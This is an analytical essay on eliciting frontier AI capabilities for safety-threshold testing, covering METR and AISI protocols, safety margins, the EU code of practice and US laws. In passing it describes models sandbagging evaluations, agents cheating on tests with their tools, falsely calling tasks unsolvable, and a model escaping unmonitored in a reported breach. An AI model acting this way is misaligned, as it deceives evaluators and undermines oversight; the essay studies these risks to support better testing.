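A standard based on the best methods, such as the EU code's call for state-of-the-art elicitation, lets outsiders compare a developer's setup with published techniques. But two teams can use the same kind of technique with very different skill. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models' gains were large and reliable across 72 runs, but they depended mainly on which model built the scaffold and how much reasoning it did to build it. Knowing that testers used a scaffold therefore reveals little about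 how much capability they elicited.

### Spending a fixed budget

In an example protocol for testing whether models can cause harm autonomously, METR (2024) suggests a limit of about one month and $2 million per evaluation. A budget is easy to plan for and check, but it doesn't measure what testers find. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that the builder's quality mattered more than how many trial evaluations it could run.

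Budgets can also go out of date. METR wrote in 2024 that agents generally didn't make good use of much more compute, but in AISI's later hacking tests, newer models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

METR's rule for individual tasks has held up better because it sets the token budget at no less than twice what a person's labour would cost. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would cost $2,000, so the model's budget would be at least $4,000. AISI paid less than $60 for its most expensive run at a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, $4,000 would buy more than 3 billion tokens.

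### Working until the score levels off

A plateau is evidence about the result of testers' work, which a budget isn't. But the score may have levelled off only for the method they are using. McFadyen and colleagues found that giving Claude Opus models feedback on their scores moved the plateau to larger token budgets. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck near the bottom while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

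An agent can decide to stop before its performance has plateaued. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes tests in which researchers kept agents working on software exploits after the agents had tried to finish. The agents achieved more, although each further 100 turns added less. Agents also reached a goal less often in runs where they judged it impossible than in other runs at the same task. Giving up may have caused some of those failures, or the agents may have given up because the runs were already going badly.

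Scaffold work may follow a similar curve. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that a few basic elements, such as a command line and a way to read and write files, bring large early gains, after which further work adds little to the success rate. The paper does not measure this.

The standards work better together than alone. Testers can use the likely attacker to decide which methods are relevant, for example whether to include retraining. They can then start with the best known of those methods and stop when results from several different approaches have levelled off.

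### METR's guidelines, step by step

METR (2024) turned a similar idea into a procedure for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work.

Testers first split the tasks into a development set, which they use to try out improvements, and a test set, which they use to get the final score. If they tuned the setup on the test tasks, the score might reflect tricks that work only on those tasks.

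They then carry out basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. They also give it a command line, room to reason step by step, and some way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills, such as using tools in the right format, needs more work before the test can begin.

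Next, testers read the transcripts of failed runs on the development set and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Correct it |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development set |
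| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may cause failures elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it, or leave it after trying to fix it on the development set |

If a model's habits cause a spurious failure, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct it. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, while one that underestimates some and overestimates others probably has poor judgement.

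Under METR's procedure, testers continue targeted work on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. If fixing the five most important types only reveals new ones, they can stop there, provided no spurious failures remain. This gives the procedure a definite stopping point, which most of the other standards lack.

Spurious failures seem to be common. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 test transcripts, found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, these agents claimed in effect that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were told to call one every turn.

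When a spurious failure appears in the final test, METR lets testers fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. This choice can determine whether a model reaches the score that triggers safety obligations. Suppose the trigger score is 50% and a model solves 15 of 40 test tasks, or 37.5%, with 9 of its 25 failures spurious. Counting those nine as successes raises the score to 60%, which is above the trigger. If testers instead rerun the nine tasks and the model solves four, it scores 47.5% and stays below the trigger. Counting all spurious failures as successes takes less work and is more cautious, but it may overstate what the model can do.

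METR also lists warning signs. If testers exclude or rerun some runs and the score falls, they may be gaming the evaluation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.

Finally, the testers write a report explaining every failure. They state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score, which would directly test the first claim.

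METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall naturally into the three groups. METR acknowledges that the procedure takes a lot of labour and can err in either direction if testers misclassify failures. If a developer's team can't greatly improve a model's capabilities in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else could make huge gains without a large effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and later progress might make the gains easy.

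### What the AI Security Institute's checklist adds

METR concentrates on finding and fixing failures. In July 2025, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarized a checklist that treats elicitation more like a scientific experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They record both failed and successful techniques in a shared format so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The checklist also covers prompt design, scaffolds and how to fix egregious failures, though AISI treats some of this advice as evolving norms because elicitation is partly a craft.

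NAAIMES refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for more detail on splitting test data three ways. Perhaps two to five items are for exploring by hand, about 70–80% are for tuning the setup, and the remaining 20–30% are for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning, and should record which settings they tried and discarded.

This protects against overfitting but can leave very few tasks for the measurement. A quarter of 40 tasks, for example, is 10. If the model solves four of them, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 17% to 69%, which is too wide to show that the model is below most triggers. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

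The checklist and the network's guidance help reviewers see whether the effort was competent, but neither specifies a total amount of effort. Competence seems at least as important as amount, given the finding that the builder's skill matters more than the number of trials.

### Two things elicitation can try to bound

More elicitation effort can help answer one kind of question much more than another. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may not be trustworthy, distinguishes the two kinds in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*

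*Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or retraining it. A team of testers stands in for the attackers. If the testers are more capable than the attackers, their best result should be at least as dangerous as anything the attackers could achieve. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The developer can judge whether the team is good enough by comparing its size, skills and time with those of the attackers.

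*Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates an upper limit on how dangerously the model itself might behave in deployment, where an input could trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing. For instance, a developer may want to know the maximum number of security holes that a model could secretly insert into the company's code. The techniques are similar, but comparing the testers with human attackers no longer shows whether the elicitation effort was sufficient, because the model may be holding back.

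Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for the final test. One of the final tasks measures whether models can secretly cooperate with one another. If the model underperforms only on that task, training on the five training tasks may not correct it, however long the training lasts. Testers would need better-chosen tasks, or separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

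Human demonstrations may also be a poor guide to a model's best performance. Redwood notes that agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training a model to work as people do could therefore make it worse at the task.

The five standards above mainly address the human-bounding question, which comes first for most misuse thresholds. For thresholds about models acting on their own, a developer could meet all five and still not know how the model would behave in deployment.

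### Leaving a margin instead of doing more work

A developer can also stop elicitation earlier and set its trigger score lower. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends setting thresholds conservative enough to offset imperfect elicitation. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers need a large margin in any case, because they can't rule out later advances in scaffolds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the dangerous level and somewhat below it, so testers can see when a model is approaching it.

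Developers have often measured the margin in training computation. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* counted both more computation and better algorithms as "scaling". *Effective compute* combines the two into one quantity. DeepMind's researchers cite Anthropic as an example of a company that set its safety buffer in effective compute, and add that others use a number of months.

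To convert such a buffer into points on a test, suppose that each doubling of effective compute raises the score by d points. A buffer that allows for a B-fold increase is then worth

m = d × log₂(B)

points. AISI reports research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. If d is 5, the margins are:

| What the margin has to cover | B | Margin in points |
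|---|---|---|
| A 4-fold increase in effective compute | 4 | 10 |
| Better elicitation, low estimate | 5 | 11.6 |
| Better elicitation, high estimate | 20 | 21.6 |
| High estimate, plus one doubling of effective compute before the next test | 40 | 26.6 |

In the first section's example, the danger level was 60 and the trigger score was 45. That 15-point margin corresponds to an 8-fold increase, which covers the low estimate for elicitation but not the high one. The duties would have to begin at a score of about 33 to cover everything in the last row.

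The conversion depends heavily on d. If each doubling added 10 points, the same 15-point margin would cover less than a 3-fold increase. Scores also rarely rise in a straight line, because near the bottom of most tests' ranges, large improvements in a model barely change the score.

A margin can't replace basic elicitation. One version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test because it refused to answer, so it would have stayed below any trigger score above zero. A margin is more useful for covering the smaller, more predictable gains that remain after testers have removed refusals and supplied good tools.

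A wide safety margin imposes safeguards on some models that don't need them. If a model is near the threshold, its developer can either do more elicitation or accept the safety obligations early. METR applies the same logic to statistical uncertainty. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, the developer either runs more tests or treats the model as over it.

### Better methods and shared tools

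One objection to all of these standards is that elicitation methods improve after release. *AI4AI at Test-Time* suggests that this could happen even if the released model stays the same, because a stronger model that comes out later could build a better scaffold for it. The stronger model doesn't exist at the time of testing, so testers can't use it to build their scaffolds.

The developer of a closed model can repeat the test. Redwood recommends doing so as scaffolds and training methods advance, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. If the new score is too high, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, as Zhang emphasizes, so it needs a larger margin from the start.

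Attackers also share tools. In the earlier calculation, nine attackers worked separately and only one had the best method. If that person publishes it, all nine can use it. Redwood answers that testers can read the same publications, so a strong team should stay ahead of lone terrorists. This seems right for public tools, provided that the developer tests again when important new ones appear. But reading publications doesn't help with tools that criminals share privately.

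Sharing also lets amateurs use scaffolds built by experts, even if they couldn't build them themselves. A test meant to represent amateurs should therefore include the best public tools.

### Does every model need the full effort?

At METR's limit of $2 million per evaluation, ten evaluations a year would cost $20 million. METR thought much more than that could be a significant expense for the smallest leading developers. Spending this on models plainly too weak to be dangerous would waste money and take skilled testers away from models near a threshold.

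Cheap tests are enough for models far below the threshold. Suppose a screening test costs $100,000 per model and clears seven of the ten models. Screening then costs $1 million and full tests of the other three cost $6 million, for a total of $7 million. Within a single evaluation, METR similarly allows testers to spend less than the whole token budget on hard tasks that the model is obviously unlikely to solve.

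METR also offered a very cautious cut-off in 2024. If a model's time horizon under METR's protocol was below one hour, METR thought that even a 4-fold increase in effective compute was unlikely to create a substantial risk of catastrophe. Leading models have since passed one hour on METR's newer measure, which it calculates differently, so mainly smaller models would now fall below such a cut-off.

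Testers can save money on the screening test by using fewer tasks and shorter runs, but they still need a version of the model that doesn't refuse and a scaffold that works.

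## What do company policies and laws require?

A developer can adopt any of these standards privately and drop it when a deadline approaches, but that is harder if the company has promised it publicly or a law requires it. Company policies contain some fairly specific promises about elicitation. US state laws mostly let developers decide how much effort to put into elicitation, while a European code of practice sets a minimum for companies that sign it.

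### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines two of the standards above: matching the attacker and using the best known methods. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what it expects the adversaries in its threat model could get out of the model. To do this, it promises certain test settings, such as using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership decide whether the company has met this standard, under the oversight of a board committee. The group also decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the policy. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them and they are available, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the elicitation was good enough.

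A low rating can also carry over to later models. If OpenAI has rated a model below High, a smaller or fine-tuned model derived from it ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe the new model is significantly more capable. An error in the first test could therefore affect a whole family of models.

Under its policy from October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to test models without safety training that could hide a capability, and to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was sufficient. Anthropic then replaced this policy with version 3.0, which is built around regular risk reports.

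Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests covered the kind of system people were likely to build. When a model reached an alert threshold, Google's own governance bodies reviewed the response.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios, although OpenAI had expanded the passage on elicitation in April 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that outside organizations will take part in the revision.

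OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 update. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices.

In a November post, OpenAI described a safety review at each stage of a model's development and wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the test results of every covered model. The post is a general account, so the looser wording may not reflect a change in the rules.

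The delay matters because OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical while the 2025 version was still the public one.

The Hugging Face attack also showed how underestimating a model's capability can lead a developer not to use a safeguard. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reports. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, which uses roughly 20% more computing.

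Who does this work is also disputed. The same article states that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is much more detailed than the company policies. It sets out how developers should handle "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model. A company that signs the code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a covered model on the EU market.

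Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation for that assessment to be "at least state-of-the-art" and to minimize the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company therefore can't defend a weak setup by showing that its competitors test the same way.

The appendix also sets two minimums:

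- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario.
- They must match the expected use of the model, including the tools and scaffolds that the company plans to give it. They must also consider those that people already use with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out similar use.

The second minimum would rule out some of the weak tests described earlier. For example, OpenAI's own products keep Astra's reasoning from one step to the next, so a risk assessment using a harness that discarded that reasoning would probably not meet this minimum.

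It is less clear whether every test must include fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 uses "such as" to introduce the list of techniques that contains fine-tuning, while the glossary reserves "including" for lists that set a minimum. This suggests that fine-tuning is an example and not compulsory in every test. It could still be necessary if a relevant misuser would be able to do it.

The first minimum depends on which misusers the company considers, and the code lets the company write its own scenarios, provided they are "appropriate". The code is far more precise about people who might steal a model. It defines non-state outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for misusers would make it easier to tell whether a company had tried hard enough.

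Matching an attacker leaves some capability undiscovered, as the calculation with nine attackers showed. The code deals with this through a safety margin, which must account for under-elicitation and improvements made after the test, but it doesn't specify the margin's size.

### Time, access and outside testers

Appendix 3.4 covers the resources that testers need:

| Resource | What the company must provide |
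|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; 20 business days or more is appropriate in most cases |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Model access | Where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and data from inside it |
| Engineering | Support for finding bugs and refusals that lower the score |
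| Expertise | People who know both the technology and the risk |

Twenty business days is about four weeks, close to the month that METR suggested in its example protocol. Before the code existed, METR had only 15 days to test o3. The twenty business days are an example of suitable timing, so a company could justify a shorter period.

The appendix mentions a helpful-only model "if it exists". Based on this wording alone, a company that has never made such a model might not have to make one. That would be hard to reconcile with the company's duty to minimize under-elicitation.

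Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with adequate access, time and other resources. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted model. It is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

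The company has to report all this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain how testers elicited and scored the model's capabilities, justify the safety margin, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

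The company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim report. The Office doesn't have to approve the elicitation before release.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how a company applies the code. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the code, which requires measurable capability tiers and state-of-the-art evaluations for this risk too. However, the document is a public summary, and the full version may contain more.

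A related problem is that the code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and Astra may have reached all of OpenAI's tiers for hacking. The highest cyber tier in the company's May document has almost the same wording as OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra has met. OpenAI may have added a higher tier since then.

### Companies that don't sign

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the EU's AI Act applies to all developers of covered models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and low test scores could support that argument.

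Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The article doesn't list elicitation methods, but an evaluation that leaves out ordinary tools would hardly reflect the state of the art.

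A developer that hasn't signed the code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. But adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

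A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. In the earlier inequality, the prospect of this fine raises H, the developer's own loss from releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards. The Commission's power to run its own evaluation may matter more, since that evaluation could reveal an elicitation gap that the company's report doesn't show.

### When a low score brings an exemption

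Appendix 2.2 allows a company to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

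The company may disregard a small increase in capability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies for the relevant risks, its developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators, give independent researchers free access after release, update its report every six months or publish a summary. The developer still has to assess the model and explain to the AI Office how the model met the conditions.

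A reference model must usually have gone through the full assessment, but one already on the market when the EU published the code in July 2025 doesn't need to have. In either case, the company must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

This comparison, like any between two models, depends on equal elicitation. With C and G as before (the best attainable score and the elicitation gap), the measured score is C − G. Ignoring any margin, the new model passes if

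C_new − C_old ≤ G_new − G_old

If the tests underestimated both models by 10 points, the errors cancel out and the comparison is correct. If they underestimated the old model by only 3 points but the new one by 15, the new model could be 12 points more capable and still pass. The code requires a margin for measurement errors, which would help if the company expected a difference of that size.

It therefore matters whether the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2 applies to these benchmarks, and the text can be read either way. Appendix 2.2 requires companies to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, a separate provision in the main part of the code. Measure 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art evaluations "as specified in Appendix 3", which contains the elicitation standard. If that reference includes the standard, testers would have to remove refusals and use good tools.

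However, the opening of Appendix 3 limits it to evaluations done during the full risk assessment. A company could argue that the benchmarks fall outside it because they only determine how much of that assessment the company needs. The code also exempts from Appendix 3 the "lighter-touch" evaluations that companies run at intervals during a model's life, and a company could argue that "light-weight benchmarks" are much the same thing.

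Appendix 3.2 seems to apply. The code uses different terms for the two kinds of test, and it exempts only the lighter-touch evaluations. Under the code, readers should also interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. An exemption based on a badly elicited score would work against that purpose. But the text is ambiguous, and the AI Office or a court could interpret it differently.

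The question matters more because of how the glossary defines "model". The term usually covers all versions of a model, including those with few or no safeguards, but in comparisons between models it means a single version. If Appendix 3.2 did not apply, a company might compare the public version of its new model with an older model and count the new model's refusals as wrong answers.

Another exemption lets signatories skip the code's security rules for a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption doesn't specify which tests should establish this. As open-weight models improve, more closed models could qualify, and a model might qualify wrongly if testing doesn't bring out its full capabilities.

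### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers based on their training compute and revenue, regardless of how their models score on tests. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its testing rules apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

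A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no minimum for tokens, attempts, fine-tuning or any other kind of elicitation.

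But the law does require a developer to follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. These rules protect the public more against a developer quietly departing from its framework than against a weak framework.

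What OpenAI must do when testing capabilities depends on which of its documents is binding. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under SB 53, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations and treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. That document doesn't repeat the Preparedness Framework's more specific promises to use the best scaffolds, test a version that rarely refuses, and include fine-tuning for open-weight models. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

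A company might therefore be able to ignore those more specific promises without violating the framework that California requires it to follow. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that falsely claimed to have used the best available scaffolds could still violate that rule.

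New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed would have gone further than California's law on testing. It would have required large developers to examine whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software, and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

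Those provisions come close to a legal duty to consider elicitation. The final Act instead largely follows California's approach, in which developers publish a framework and must comply with it. It also lets developers decide how much elicitation to do, as California does.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which SB 53 does not. Audits are most useful when a company's policy is specific. If the policy promises tests on a helpful-only model, an auditor can look for records of those tests. If it promises only "appropriate" elicitation, the auditor has little to check the company's testing against, and the company could pass even if that testing was weak.

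California also took OpenAI to court in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He criticized those incidents and the company's culture, so the case may reveal little about how the state would enforce a promise on elicitation.

### The White House accord

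In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. OpenAI described its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro.

OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

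The first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. They could show that a safeguard works well without examining whether OpenAI had not applied it to another model because a test failed to draw out that model's full capabilities.

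## Should regulators specify the test protocol?

US state laws leave most choices about elicitation to developers. A regulator could instead make some of these choices itself. It could fix the whole protocol, so that every developer uses the same scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, or it could set a minimum that developers may exceed. It could also impose a general duty to use the best methods and leave the settings to the developer, or have a government body or an appointed tester run the test.

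### Who has proposed each design

The European Union already combines two of these approaches. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes a general duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations, and the code of practice adds a minimum standard based on the relevant misusers and the model's expected use.

A fully fixed protocol seems to have the least support. The closest American example is the AITE programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. CDO Magazine reports that the programme will compare companies' models using common datasets, scoring methods and metrics, and will keep the data out of model training. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover the capabilities in developers' safety thresholds.

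Several American proposals would have the government run or supervise the test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced in August that the framework was finished but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date.

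The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model.

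Anthropic's draft bill relies on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

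### What NIST and CAISI advise

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced CAISI's draft guidance, AI 800-2. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, and CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems, including developers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) builds on this draft and distinguishes between generating a model's outputs and scoring them. Evaluators should score every model in the same way. But if they want to know what each model can do, they can use different prompts and settings for each, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability. Threshold evaluations are meant to find out what a model can do, so this is an argument against fixing the whole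 protocol.

Any protocol also needs a rule for handling cheating. CAISI found that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests, and built software that searches old transcripts for signs of cheating.

NIST's later guidance is more flexible still. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's own objectives. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) approves of the lack of a standard list of tests, citing the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. This flexibility suits a company deciding whether an AI product fits its needs, but it works less well for a legal trigger because a developer that sets the objectives also has a lot of control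 over the result.

NIST's newest document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may be its most relevant. NIST opened a draft for public comment in November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra help that people get from a model. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

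### One model under four designs

The invented model from earlier shows what each design would change. Its developer's safety obligations begin at a score of 50%. The model scores between 30% and 73%, depending on whether refusals count as failures, which scaffold it has, and whether it gets one attempt per task or five. Suppose the regulator's fixed protocol and its minimum both specify a helpful-only version, the basic scaffold and five attempts:

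| Design | What the developer can no longer do | What remains open | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Choose any of the three settings | Nothing | 67% |
| Minimum | Count refusals as failures, or allow fewer than five attempts | Whether to build the better scaffold | 67% or 73% |
| Duty to use the best methods | Count refusals as failures, or keep the basic scaffold | The number of attempts | 47.5% or 73% |
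| Government test of a helpful-only version | Choose any of the three settings | The agency's scaffold and number of attempts | 37.5% to 73% |

The general duty lets the developer choose how many attempts the model gets at each task, which is the choice that matters most here. With one attempt per task, the model stays below the threshold that triggers safety obligations, and the developer could defend that choice.

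The fixed protocol works only if the regulator chooses it well. If the regulator had specified one attempt, the official score would be 37.5%, even for a developer that wanted to test more thoroughly. Setting a minimum of one attempt would be a less harmful mistake, because a conscientious developer could still run five.

### The case for and against a fixed protocol

A fixed protocol makes it easier to compare developers with one another and each new model with the last. It also makes disputes easier to resolve, because records can show whether a model had five attempts, while deciding whether a setup was state of the art takes expert judgement. A fixed protocol also prevents the developer from choosing between pass@1 and pass@2 after seeing which one keeps the model below the trigger.

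The main drawback is that the protocol would become outdated quickly. A token limit that seemed ample in 2024 could now cut many runs short, and the protocol would probably miss more of what models can do with each generation. Updating it would also take time. NIST allowed 60 days for comments on AI 800-2 and about 90 on the uplift draft, even though both are only voluntary guidance.

A single scaffold would also suit some models better than others, as METR found with ReAct and Triframe. The regulator could specify several scaffolds and count each model's best result, but the tests would cost more.

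Developers could also tune their models to a protocol they know in advance. Unlike on an advertised benchmark, they benefit from a low score on a threshold evaluation, so a developer might remove training data about the tested tasks but not about equally dangerous ones. Secret questions make this harder. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale keeps the data private because models can overfit to widely distributed tests. But secret questions don't help if the protocol's token limit is too low.

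These objections mostly concern scaffolds, tools and token budgets. They are much weaker as arguments against fixing the scoring code, the treatment of refusals and cheating, the value of k for each threat, and the choice between a point estimate and an upper bound. A regulator could fix those and set a minimum for everything else. That seems better than fixing the whole protocol, and it is close to the distinction NAAIMES draws between scoring and settings.

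### Europe's old car test

A standard test can still leave room for favourable choices, as European car regulation has shown. Until 2017, carmakers measured new models' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test of about 20 minutes. Every car followed the same pattern of speeds, but the rules were flexible in other ways. Manufacturers could test at any laboratory temperature between 20 and 30°C, start with a fully charged battery, and declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the measured one.

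The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official emissions figures for new cars with fuel records from real drivers. It found that the cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. It attributed much of the increase to manufacturers increasingly using the leeway the test allowed. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell by 30%, from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adjusted for the gap, it fell by only 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams.

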